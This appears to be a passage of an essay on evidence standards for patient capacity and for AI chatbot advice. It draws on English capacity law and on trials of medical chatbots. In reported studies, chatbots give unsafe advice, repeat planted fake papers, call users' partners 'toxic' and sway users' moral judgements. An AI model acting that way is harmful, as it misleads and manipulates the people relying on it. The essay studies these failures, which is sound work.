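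Wilks also denied that requiring more ability really differs from requiring more evidence of it. He argued that a teacher who sets an easier exam lowers the standard students must meet to pass, rather than just checking less carefully whether they meet the same standard.

Pugh answers that an easy exam passes some students who haven't learnt the material, but doesn't change what counts as learning it. He compares this with a test for a virus. Suppose people are infectious once their viral load reaches 100, but the test can only show whether it is above 50. If the authorities quarantine everyone who tests positive, they will quarantine some people who aren't infectious. Then the virus mutates and people become infectious at 50. The authorities use the same test, but now everyone they quarantine is infectious. We can explain why quarantine has become easier to justify only if we distinguish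 being infectious from testing positive.

However, Wilks has a point about one way of asking for more evidence. Suppose good students know 80% of the answers and weak students know 60%, and the teacher wants to pass only the good ones. She can change the pass mark or the length of the exam:

| Exam | Good students who fail | Weak students who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, pass mark 7 | 12% | 38% |
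| 10 questions, pass mark 9 | 62% | 5% |
| 100 questions, pass mark 70 | under 1% | about 2% |

If an examiner raises the pass mark on a short exam, she stops most of the weak students from passing but also fails most of the good ones. She would make far fewer mistakes of both kinds with an exam ten times as long and the same percentage pass mark, though she would have ten times as much to mark.

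A doctor who says he needs more evidence of a patient's capacity may hold the same ten-minute interview and require her to perform better in it. Wilks is right that this, in effect, raises the level of ability she needs to pass. Or the doctor may talk to her for longer, come back the next day and consult a specialist. He can then keep the same pass mark and still be more confident in the result.

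### Which mistake to avoid

Thomas Douglas argued for changing the pass mark in a short 2022 editorial. He agreed that the ability a patient needs is different from the level she must show in a test. His argument about the test, as Pugh describes it, starts from the observation that doctors usually offer treatments that are good for their patients. Suppose Joe lacks capacity but his doctors wrongly believe he has it. The mistake does little harm if he has agreed to the operation, because he still gets an operation that is good for him, but it may kill him if he has refused. So the doctors have more reason to avoid this mistake when he refuses, and they should require him to show more capacity.

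Pugh objects that this counts only one of the possible mistakes. If Joe has capacity but the doctors decide he lacks it, they will operate on a man who has validly refused. That is a serious wrong even if the operation is good for his health, and it tends to get worse as the stakes rise. A decision about life-saving treatment may affect how far Joe's whole life follows his values, while a decision about an antibiotic hardly affects this. A higher pass mark would protect more patients who lack capacity, but doctors would also overrule more patients who have it.

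Pugh would therefore keep the same pass mark and improve the evidence. Better evidence can correct a mistake in either direction, as in an example he adapts from the official guidance on English capacity law. Elliot agreed to move into a care home after long discussions with his daughter. He has since broken his leg, and he tells hospital staff that he doesn't want to go back. The nurses think he may be depressed and confused. A specialist in old-age psychiatry might find that he isn't depressed, which could stop the staff from wrongly overruling him. His daughter might tell them that his new wishes contradict everything he used to say, which could stop them from accepting a confused decision without discussing it further.

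A more thorough assessment also takes up specialists' scarce time, tires the patient, and may distress him by questioning whether he can think for himself. Pugh adds that such questioning may even damage his trust in his own judgement. These drawbacks are justified when Joe refuses a life-saving operation, because either mistake would be grave, but they may not be when he agrees to it. Joe's refusal therefore gets a more thorough assessment than his consent would, but he has to meet the same standard.

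Pugh's view is the more convincing of the two where better evidence is available, but Douglas's question remains once the evidence or the time runs out. Suppose doctors have done everything they can and think it 60% likely that a patient has the capacity to refuse life-saving treatment. Treating her would probably override a valid refusal, but not treating her would carry a 40% chance of letting someone die who never understood her choice. Pugh holds that respecting a person's own decision takes priority over protecting her interests, but that doesn't settle how much weight to give a decision that may not be her own. Lord Donaldson's answer to such doubt was to preserve life.

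More evidence doesn't always bring agreement either. In Miss T's case, the first judge changed his mind about her capacity after hearing from the doctors and nurses in person, and Lord Donaldson then drew the opposite conclusion from the case. Pugh acknowledges that there is no gold standard for assessing capacity. He relies on the modest assumption that thorough assessments are usually more accurate than quick ones, and most practitioners appear to share it. The psychiatrists Kane and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that a riskier decision calls for a more intensive assessment, though some raised the threshold for risky decisions and others wanted more evidence that the patient had capacity.

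### Risk in the Mental Capacity Act

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs most health and welfare decisions in England and Wales for adults who may lack capacity. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain makes her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. An unwise decision is not enough by itself to show that she lacks capacity.

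Lord Donaldson's sliding scale doesn't appear in the Act. Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin (2024) argue in *Risk and Capacity* that the Act raises neither the ability required nor the standard of proof as the risk grows. The Law Commission, whose proposals led to the Act, doubted that a serious decision required "greater capacity" and thought that a patient need only understand it in broad terms. It did expect courts to want stronger proof when the consequences were grave. But in the 2008 child protection case *Re B*, the House of Lords ruled that civil courts have only one standard of proof, which is that something is more likely than not. Courts must also use it to decide capacity under the Act.

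Risk still matters indirectly, because the relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. Shipsides and colleagues imagine two men recovering from similar head injuries who both want to make a risky investment. One would invest a tiny fraction of his savings and the other nearly all of them. The second man must understand what losing the money would mean, including how he would then pay for his care. He may therefore lack capacity even if the first man has it, although both must meet the same legal standard. The puzzle about Joe also does not arise under the Act, because he must understand the consequences of having the operation and of not having it, whichever he chooses.

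Shipsides and colleagues admit that this works only when riskier decisions are also more complicated. "You will die without this operation" is easy to understand. For a decision like that, the Act's main response to risk is a more careful assessment. A 2013 European Court of Human Rights ruling against Ukraine supports the same approach. The court found a violation of the right to life because doctors had taken a patient's refusals of life-saving treatment at face value, although he showed signs of a mental disorder.

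Most assessments of capacity never reach a court. The law protects carers and doctors who take reasonable steps to establish whether a patient lacks capacity, and who reasonably believe that she does and that they are acting in her best interests. Shipsides and colleagues expect the bar for a reasonable belief to be low when staff have little time and could save her life. So the evidence required to overrule a patient can vary with the risk in practice, even though the standard of proof in court does not.

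### A chatbot in the patient's place

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to stop her blood thinner before having a tooth out. If the ability required rises with risk, the chatbot must get more of these questions right to count as competent than it would for questions about hay fever tablets. If only the evidence required rises, it could be equally accurate on both subjects, but somebody must have tested it more thoroughly on blood thinners.

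Wilks's comparison with an acrobat works for the chatbot, though not for the patient. Advice is meant to be right, so a chatbot that gives wrong advice has failed at its task, just as an acrobat fails by falling. How good the chatbot needs to be therefore depends on what happens when it fails. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time may be good enough for advice on hay fever, but not for advice on stopping a blood thinner if the action threshold for that is 98%.

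Pugh's argument about evidence also applies here, for a different reason. The accuracy the chatbot needs depends on the ratio of the harm from following wrong advice to the benefit from following right advice, but the value of verifying that accuracy depends on the size of both. If one question concerns a mild rash and another a possible stroke, and the harm is 49 times the benefit in both, the chatbot needs to be right 98% of the time in both. But it makes sense to spend far more on verifying that accuracy for the stroke question. The two supposedly rival views in the medical dispute can therefore both be right about an adviser, since the required accuracy rises when the harm grows relative to the benefit, and the required evidence rises when more is at stake overall.

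The puzzle about consent and refusal mostly disappears when the adviser is a chatbot. A chatbot could be good enough to rely on when it tells the patient to keep taking her tablets until she has spoken to her dentist, but not when it tells her to stop. Both answers require the same medical knowledge, but wrongly telling her to continue may lead to a longer bleed, while wrongly telling her to stop may lead to a stroke. Requiring more for one answer than the other seemed unfair to Joe because it took a decision away from him, but a chatbot loses nothing when a patient ignores it.

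But the patient may lose a good deal, so Pugh's complaint that Douglas counted only one mistake still applies. Suppose a hospital wants to recommend a chatbot to patients on blood thinners and will accept only one that makes no errors on 20 test questions. It will reject about a third of the chatbots that are right 98% of the time and accept about 12% of those that are right only 90% of the time. The hospital would do better to ask many more questions and allow a few errors.

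Saks's question is as hard to answer for chatbots as it is for patients. The action threshold depends on how much a patient minds a bleed compared with a stroke, so a developer or hospital that sets one threshold for everyone is applying its own judgement of harm, which some patients may not share.

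## Where do the comparisons with medicine fail?

Medicine has ways of deciding when to accept a patient's choice, a doctor's advice or a drug maker's claims, and all of them can help set a standard for AI advice. But a chatbot differs from a patient, a doctor and a drug, and some of the differences change how much evidence to require.

### Chatbots and patients

Doctors assess a patient's capacity for one decision at a time. A patient may be unable to manage her investments and still be able to refuse an operation. This part of the comparison holds for AI. A chatbot that gives good advice about hay fever may give bad advice about blood thinners, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is competent in general.

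The comparison with a patient's capacity to make decisions fails when there is no evidence either way. The law presumes that adults have capacity because finding that they lack it takes away their right to decide. Ignoring a chatbot doesn't take away any right of the chatbot's, so there is no similar reason to presume that an untested one gives good advice.

If a developer blocks all answers about blood thinners, a patient who can't reach a dentist loses advice that may have been right. Someone might argue that the presumption should therefore protect the user instead. The possible loss is a good reason to let her ask, but it gives her no reason to believe the answer. The man with chest pain should still call an ambulance if an untested chatbot tells him to, but a patient shouldn't stop her blood thinner on an untested chatbot's advice.

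A finding about capacity also concerns one patient, whereas a fault in a chatbot can mislead everyone who asks the same question. Suppose 10,000 patients ask a question that doctors get wrong 2% of the time. If each patient sees a different doctor and the doctors' mistakes are independent, about 200 patients will get wrong advice, and the number will rarely fall outside 170 to 230. If they all ask one chatbot that gives everyone the same answer and has a 2% chance of being wrong, the average is still 200, but there is a 2% chance that all 10,000 get wrong advice, and otherwise nobody does.

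Real chatbots fall in between, because their answers vary with the wording of the question. But their mistakes cluster, even across companies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave 60 written cases to six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked how urgently each patient needed care. Four of the cases were clear emergencies. When the models answered these in the format of an earlier study, they understated the urgency in 8 of 48 answers, and all 8 concerned the same description of an asthma attack. Each model answered each case twice, so at least four of the six must have made this mistake.

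False information can also reach many users at once. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes fake papers about an invented disease, which included a line saying the whole paper was made up. Within weeks, chatbots mentioned the disease to users who described their symptoms. In a related study, the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims and the least reliable more than half. Companies have since updated many of those models.

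Second opinions are less useful when the advisers share the same mistakes. Agreement from an independent adviser gives a user more reason to trust a chatbot's answer, but asking the same chatbot again may add almost nothing. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) found that a model still understated the urgency of warning signs even with settings that made its answers more consistent.

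Checking an answer is also more worthwhile when many people receive it. Certainty about the tax switch was worth only £2 to the piano teacher, but if 1,000 teachers in her position got the same answer from the same chatbot, certainty would be worth £2,000 to them together, and one accountant could settle the question for all of them for £300. A developer may therefore have good reason to test advice thoroughly even when each user has little at stake, unlike a doctor assessing one patient's capacity to choose between two antibiotics.

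Finally, the person making the assessment often knows less. A psychiatrist who assesses a patient usually knows more than the patient does about the illness and its treatment, whereas people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) describes the typical medical encounter as a vulnerable person meeting an expert, but a vulnerable person who consults a chatbot has to assess the chatbot.

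Experts can partly evaluate a chatbot for a patient, as a hospital does if it tests one before recommending it. That solves most of the problem of judging the chatbot's general record. But the patient can't tell from those tests whether a particular answer is right when she has forgotten to mention a blood clot she had last month.

### Chatbots and doctors

Patients don't usually test their doctors either. They rely on a licence, which shows that the doctor has passed exams and worked under supervision. Chatbots would qualify if exams alone were enough. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

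An exam reveals more about a person than about a chatbot, because human abilities tend to go together. A student who has learnt which drugs cause bleeding can usually also ask a patient what she takes, notice if she misunderstands the question, and admit when he isn't sure. Examiners can therefore test some of these abilities and infer the rest, but that inference is much less safe with a chatbot.

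A randomised trial shows how badly the comparison with medicine can fail. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. One scenario described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another a new mother with constant breathlessness and exhaustion. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some got help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which are large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. The control group could use any source they liked, and The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* lists internet searches, their own experience and the National Health Service website.

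On their own, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

The 94.9% figure measures diagnosis, and an examiner who saw only that would have passed all three models. The models were much worse at saying what to do, even with no user involved. For anyone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot, the most important result is that the control participants did just as well without one, so on average the models didn't help.

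The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes replied with misleading information. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that small changes in wording could produce very different answers, and that users struggled to tell good advice from bad when they got both together.

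The participants weren't ill, however, and people describing their own symptoms might give more detail, or might panic and give less. The three models are old, and current ones are much more capable. A larger trial could show whether that added capability has helped. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people, who judged a case before and after using either a search engine or the Chinese model DeepSeek. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

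Tests of newer models without human users suggest that part of the problem remains. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and become more worrying. In one, a patient who is vomiting suspects food poisoning and only later mentions that she has diabetes and has skipped her insulin, which could mean a life-threatening emergency. In July 2026, the researchers sent the messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models began the vomiting case by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines.

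A doctor with the same knowledge of diabetes would probably have asked. Taking a history is a large part of diagnosis. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

Hua and colleagues also instructed the models to ask the most important questions first. The number of conversations that began with home-care advice fell from 9 to 0, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines at the start. The test was small, with each model run once on each case, but it shows that a few lines of instructions can change how a model behaves without changing its medical knowledge.

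Models can also be good at one task and weak at a related one. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, found that 21 models had improved at diagnosis when given full information but were still weak at listing possible diagnoses when information was lacking. *PSEBench* (2026) tested 15 models on sorting reports of patient safety incidents. Some got most verdicts right but scored as low as 36.5% at detecting that information was missing.

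Exams can make models look worse as well as better. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an asthma case 25 times and asked it to rate the urgency by choosing a letter. The model understated the urgency every time, but when it could answer in its own words, it recommended emergency care all 25 times. A medical student would be unlikely to recommend an ambulance in an essay and then choose an appointment in the next day or two on a multiple-choice exam.

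Free-form answers don't always score higher, though. On the 60 cases from the earlier study, models scored 78.7% when they answered patient-style messages freely and 81.8% in the original exam format. Part of the difference arose because prose answers were hard to convert into one of four categories. A single exam score is therefore weak evidence for or against a model.

Licensing also works because a doctor who gives careless advice may lose her licence, so she has reason to take care even in situations no exam covered. A chatbot has no career to protect, but its maker has money to lose. Etkin and Joralemon, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, expect that courts may increasingly ask whether a chatbot gave unsafe guidance on which people would foreseeably rely. Liability could replace some of the discipline that licensing provides, but only after someone has been harmed and has shown that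 the chatbot was responsible.

Supporters of licensing can fairly point out that new doctors work under supervision after their exams before they work alone, and a chatbot could start the same way. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in the US, where AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, interviewed 98 patients before urgent primary care appointments. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the patients' doctors. Clinicians monitored the conversations and never had to stop one for safety, though the researchers found one invented statement and clinicians added clarifications in five cases.

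This is much better evidence than an exam score, because it tests asking, listening and advising together with real patients. But a true rate of about 3% could still produce no safety stops in 98 conversations. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group, took place at one hospital, and was funded by Google's parent company. The study supports using AMIE with a clinician watching and a doctor's appointment to follow, but it provides little evidence about someone using a chatbot alone at home.

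Supervisors can also miss errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each made 16 decisions with help from a model. Some of the model's answers or citations were wrong, which the physicians' invitations didn't mention. The model made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have.

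### Chatbots and drugs

A junior doctor is still the same person when supervision ends, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. Drug approval might seem a better comparison, because it concerns products and the companies that sell them. Adam Mahdi, who worked on the Oxford trial, argues that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users just as new medicines need clinical trials.

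He is right about the kind of evidence. Before approving a drug, regulators want to know whether patients who take it do better than patients who don't, however promising its chemistry looks. Bean and colleagues asked the same question about chatbots, and the models' near-perfect exam scores would not have predicted the answer.

A drug is a fixed substance, so the tablets a patient buys next year should contain the same ingredient as the ones in the trial. A chatbot's name doesn't guarantee that the underlying model is the same. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models. Hua and colleagues used a label for OpenAI's model that points to whichever version is current, so the label doesn't identify exactly which version they tested. By the time Bean and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the developers of all three models they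 had tested had released successors.

A chatbot's advice also depends on how the patient asks. If she describes the same headache differently, she may well get different advice, whereas the ingredients of a tablet stay the same. Groups of AI agents that pass work to one another are even harder to test because, as Ranisch and Salloch note, their interactions make their behaviour difficult to predict.

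Regulators also approve drugs for stated uses, but people ask the best-known chatbots about anything from medical problems to holidays. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) calls them "everything chatbots" for this reason. A trial of a chatbot's advice on headaches is weak evidence about its advice on stopping a blood thinner, and nobody could run a separate trial for every question people ask.

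One solution is to approve a particular version of a chatbot for a particular use. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* supports limiting approval to particular uses. It found that three models answered many questions about breathing problems accurately and safely, but all three sometimes understated how urgently a patient needed care and made major safety errors. It concludes that they might help with some low-risk educational tasks, but should not independently decide on emergency care or changes to medication or oxygen.

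Trials are also much easier to design when a chatbot does only one task. Tao, Zhou and Ding report a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot designed with local patients and staff. Patients' average score for ease of communication was 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without it. Results were equivalent whether patients used PreA alone or with human help. Evidence like this could justify less supervision for one task in one setting.

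Approval for named uses has two weaknesses. First, a specialised product may give worse advice than a general one. In the study EMARKETER reports, general models scored between 77% and 88% on realistic healthcare conversations, while two specialised clinical tools scored about 62%. If approval steered people from the general models to those tools, it could leave them worse off. Second, users will still ask about whatever worries them, even if it falls outside the approved use. When a doctor prescribes a drug for an unapproved use, the doctor takes responsibility for the choice, but a chatbot user who goes beyond the approved use has no such protection. The chatbot could protect her by declining to answer, but she might then miss good advice.

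Updates are a further problem, because after each one a developer can rerun thousands of written test questions but can't recruit another 1,298 people. Written tests can't be relied on to confirm that later versions are no worse than the one in the trial, since Bean and colleagues found that neither standard tests nor simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people. Approving named uses therefore works well for a narrow chatbot that seldom changes, but much less well for the general chatbots most people use.

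The other solution is to monitor a chatbot after release, as regulators do with drugs. This could find problems that no trial had covered, but harm from a chatbot is harder to trace. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut down on chloride. It told him to replace table salt with sodium bromide, and he ended up in hospital with hallucinations and paranoia. His doctors couldn't see the conversation. Researchers writing in *Nature Health* use his case to argue that chatbots often cause harm without leaving a trace that doctors or regulators can find, whereas reporting systems can capture harm from drugs.

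Health records can reveal some of the harm from chatbot use. A study of Danish psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 found 38 cases where chatbot use had caused harm, for example by reinforcing delusions (discussed in Reiter, 2026, *AI in Healthcare*). Those cases involved fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients. But the study could count only harm that somebody had mentioned and a clinician had written down, so the true number may be much higher. The percentage also doesn't measure the risk to chatbot users, because many of the patients may never have used a chatbot.

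Developers have the opposite problem, because they can see the conversations but not what happened afterwards. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker. The logs recorded users' symptoms, the advice they got and what they said they would do next, but people who say they will see a doctor may not go. WOKV's *Apple launches an AI health tool as part of a research study* reports that the study will examine whether users understand and trust the tool's answers. That addresses one cause of the Oxford results, but ratings and surveys won't show whether the advice was right.

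Monitoring could eventually work better for chatbots than for drugs. A developer that keeps records of conversations can search them for everyone who received the same dangerous answer and correct the fault for all future users at once, whereas a drug company can't check what its customers have at home. But someone first has to notice that the answer was dangerous, often by connecting a conversation to an illness. The *Nature Health* researchers want companies to give users access to their chat histories and to build systems that flag harmful advice. If the man with bromide poisoning had been able to show his doctors the conversation, they could have reported the answer before anyone else followed it.

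## Should the standard rise when a decision shapes the person's own life?

The carer who asks a chatbot whether to give up her job has a lot to lose either way, so, like a patient on a blood thinner, she has reason to want good evidence before she acts. But unlike the patient's decision, hers will also determine how she spends her days for years and what kind of daughter she becomes. Some philosophers would ask more of an adviser for that reason alone. Others conclude that because the decision is so much her own, she may take advice on it from anyone she likes.

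### Importance without harm

Suppose the carer is rich, professional nurses will look after her parent equally well whether or not she stays at work, and her employer will hold her job open. Bad advice would then do little harm to her finances, health or prospects, but it would still matter whether she or the chatbot had made the decision. A decision can also be dangerous without being personal. A patient who follows a dentist's wrong advice about when to take her blood thinner may have a stroke, but few patients would feel that their lives were less their own because a dentist had set the time.

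In medical ethics, *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh, 2015) treats harm and importance as separate considerations. Den Hartogh thinks doctors should weigh four things together when deciding whether to respect a patient's unwise choice: her ability to decide, the harm the choice may do her, its importance by her own values, and how far overruling her would intrude on her life. A law that makes moped riders wear helmets is easy to justify because it prevents serious injuries, intrudes very little and threatens few people's sense of who they are. Force-feeding might prevent an equally serious harm, but it intrudes far more, and the person may be refusing food for reasons central to her life.

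John Stuart Mill and Joel Feinberg held that only ability matters, and that nobody may overrule an able adult for her own good. In reply, den Hartogh asks how much ability is enough. If all that matters is that people run their own lives, anyone who can tell two options apart and pick one should qualify, including many people with dementia, and hardly anyone accepts that. But if what matters is shaping a life by long-held values, some decisions put much more at risk than others, even when the person's welfare is safe, and it is reasonable to require more ability for those decisions. Den Hartogh explores this argument without fully committing to it, and he warns that an assessor who looks for a patient's lasting values may impose his own.

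When a decision is more important, there is more reason to require greater ability from the patient making it, but wrongly overruling her is also a graver mistake, as Pugh argued. This second effect is much weaker with an adviser, because a hospital or developer that demands more of a chatbot doesn't take the decision away from the carer. The carer loses something only if the chatbot then refuses to discuss her question, and how much she loses depends on whom else she can ask.

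### Two reasons to leave the choice to her

The philosopher Dworkin (1986), asking what we owe to people with dementia in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argued that people should be able to live by their own character and convictions, even if they sometimes live badly. On this view, it matters that a person makes her own decisions even if someone else could decide better. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, an essay on his view, describes this as protecting a person's integrity and individuality rather than her best interests. Dworkin rejected the idea that we should respect people's choices because they generally know their own interests best, which would make their choices good evidence of what is good for them. His reason was that this is untrue of many people who don't have dementia, such as smokers who never give up.

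These answers have different implications for AI advice. Suppose trials showed that people who followed a chatbot's career advice were happier ten years later than people who decided for themselves. If the carer's choice matters only as a guide to her interests, she should follow the chatbot, because it is a better guide. If her choice matters because the life is hers, the trials are useful evidence but don't show that she should let the chatbot decide, because a life that someone else chose for her could go well and still be less her own.

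Most people probably care both about being happy and about directing their own lives. Evidence that AI advice makes people happier, however strong, can't show that they are still directing their own lives when they follow it.

### What would the right answer be?

The formula for the action threshold uses p, the probability that the advice is right, so it works only if there is a right answer. A decision about a blood thinner has one, because one course carries less risk of serious harm than the other. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that the choice of a career always does. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a "hard choice", in which each option is worth choosing, neither is better overall, and the difficulty isn't due to ignorance. The person makes one option right for her by committing to it.

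If the carer faces a hard choice, there is no right answer for the chatbot to find before she decides, so nobody can score its accuracy. But not every career question is hard in this sense. She may be about to leave a job she loves only because she has overestimated the price of home care, and then knowing the correct price would settle the question.

Defining right advice as advice that fits the user's own values is difficult because those values can change. Lang imagines a personalised adviser that models both the user as she is and the person she would like to be, and gives advice that brings her closer to the second. When she changes her mind about who she would like to be, the adviser must either hold her to the values she started with or follow whatever she now says she values. Both policies will sometimes fail her. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

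His example is a vegetarian who has started eating meat again. When the adviser reminds her of her aim, she says it isn't her aim. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have changed. She may also still hold the old value and be making excuses, which can sound very much like a change of heart in a conversation.

The carer could present the same difficulty. In January she tells the chatbot that family comes first and that she wants to be someone who would give up a job for a parent. In June, after a promotion, she says her work matters more than she had realised. Advice to leave her job would fit what she said in January but conflict with what she said in June. Asking her again in five years may not help, because she might have learned to value whichever she chose, caring or office work, more than the other.

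Dworkin faced an older version of this problem. A person with dementia may now want things that conflict with what he asked for when he was well, and what is best for him today may not make his life better as a whole. Dworkin's emphasis on integrity supports following the earlier wishes. *Advance decisions in dementia* objects that the patient still has a sense of liberty that deserves some respect. Philosophers still disagree about this, so a developer can't look up the correct answer and train a chatbot to give it.

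In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) describe an AI agent they built for advance care planning, in which people set out the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. In workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 40 or over told the agent what they valued, including how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable illness to the last weeks of a terminal one, and chose whether they would want doctors to attempt resuscitation in each. They saw the agent's recommendation only after choosing.

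People said they agreed with the agent's recommendation in 65 of the 75 decisions, or 86.7%. In nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person changed their mind. The agent had matched people's first choices in only 56 decisions, about 75%. That may still be respectable, since human proxies misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to research that Sim and colleagues cite. But the 86.7% figure counts the nine changes of mind as agreement, and these are hard to interpret. The agent's explanation may have helped people see what their values implied, or they may have been swayed by a fluent argument.

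### The case for demanding more

Factual errors often come to light through their effects, such as illness after a wrong dose or a bill after wrong tax advice. But if a chatbot gradually persuades the carer that a sense of duty to one's parents is mere sentimentality, she will stay at work and feel that she chose well. The chatbot has changed the values she would have used to recognise its influence as bad, and no outside fact will correct the mistake. On this argument, somebody should have to show beforehand that the adviser doesn't influence people in this way, with stronger evidence the more a decision shapes a person's life.

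*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) backs part of this argument. It holds that people govern themselves only if they have both the ability to decide well and values that are really their own, and that AI support can damage either. A radiologist can see when a patient has moved during a scan and knows not to trust the image, but AI systems seldom give users such a signal. The paper adds that when people use AI to pursue their goals, their values may shift without their noticing.

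*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude over about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. Claude models rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on three dangers: that the user would form false beliefs, hand moral judgements to the chatbot, or hand over decisions and actions that ought to express the user's own values. When people rated a sample, over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of theirs.

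Severe cases were rare. The most common danger, that of forming false beliefs, was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe danger of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and wellness and under 1% of those about software. In some conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

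These ratings measure what could go wrong, and Sharma and colleagues found much less evidence that it had. In 0.018% of conversations, there were signs that users had acted against their own values, as when they sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%. The researchers found no case in that sample where a user had visibly adopted a moral judgement that wasn't her own, which is what one would expect whether such influence is rare or by its nature hard to see. They also couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so they would have missed most regrets.

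The users' own ratings are better evidence for a higher standard. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, conversations that posed a moderate or severe danger got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average where they had taken up false beliefs. A developer therefore can't treat users' approval as proof that its chatbot leaves their judgement intact.

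Experiments on moral advice suggest how such influence might work. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people in the UK everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds a buyer who will pay $300. In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. The advice swayed them about equally whether it was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a human with a PhD in philosophy, although they rated the human as more reliable.

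In the second experiment, 490 people tried out an AI adviser before it advised them on a dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to be useless. It told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. People rated this adviser much lower than the good one, but its advice on the dilemma changed their answers just as much.

In the third, 663 people received a recommendation to take the selfish option. Some saw good reasons for it, some saw only a restatement of the dilemma, and some saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel unappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale, and good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way, which the researchers hadn't predicted. They conclude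 that people follow the AI's recommendation unless something about the advice looks obviously wrong.

These results support the case for a higher standard, because they suggest that AI advice can change people's moral judgements without its reasons persuading them. But the dilemmas were small and imaginary, and people may be harder to sway when deciding whether to leave work to care for their own parent.

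### The case for leaving people alone

People have always taken advice about their lives from priests, sisters, horoscopes and strangers, and nobody tests these sources first. Deciding whom to listen to is part of running one's own life. If the carer's decision matters so much because it is hers, that seems a poor reason to let a regulator or a company choose her advisers. Any test would also need a definition of bad influence, and people disagree about that as deeply as they do about careers and families. Examiners might disagree, for example, about whether a chatbot that encourages her to put her parent first is wise or oppressive.

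Mill argued that if a man is about to cross a bridge that is going to collapse, you may stop him to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the canyon. But if he knows the danger and still wants to cross, you must let him. By the same reasoning, a developer may warn the carer that nobody has tested its chatbot on questions like hers, but should not stop her from asking. Even Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone need not be harmful, and that some adults choose to put themselves under another's authority.

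The UK trial of GPT-4o's personal advice gives this view some support. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 people to discuss either a personal problem or, in the control group, their hobbies with a chatbot. About three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received some suggestions. People followed advice about careers less often than advice about health (64.8% against 73.0%). Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

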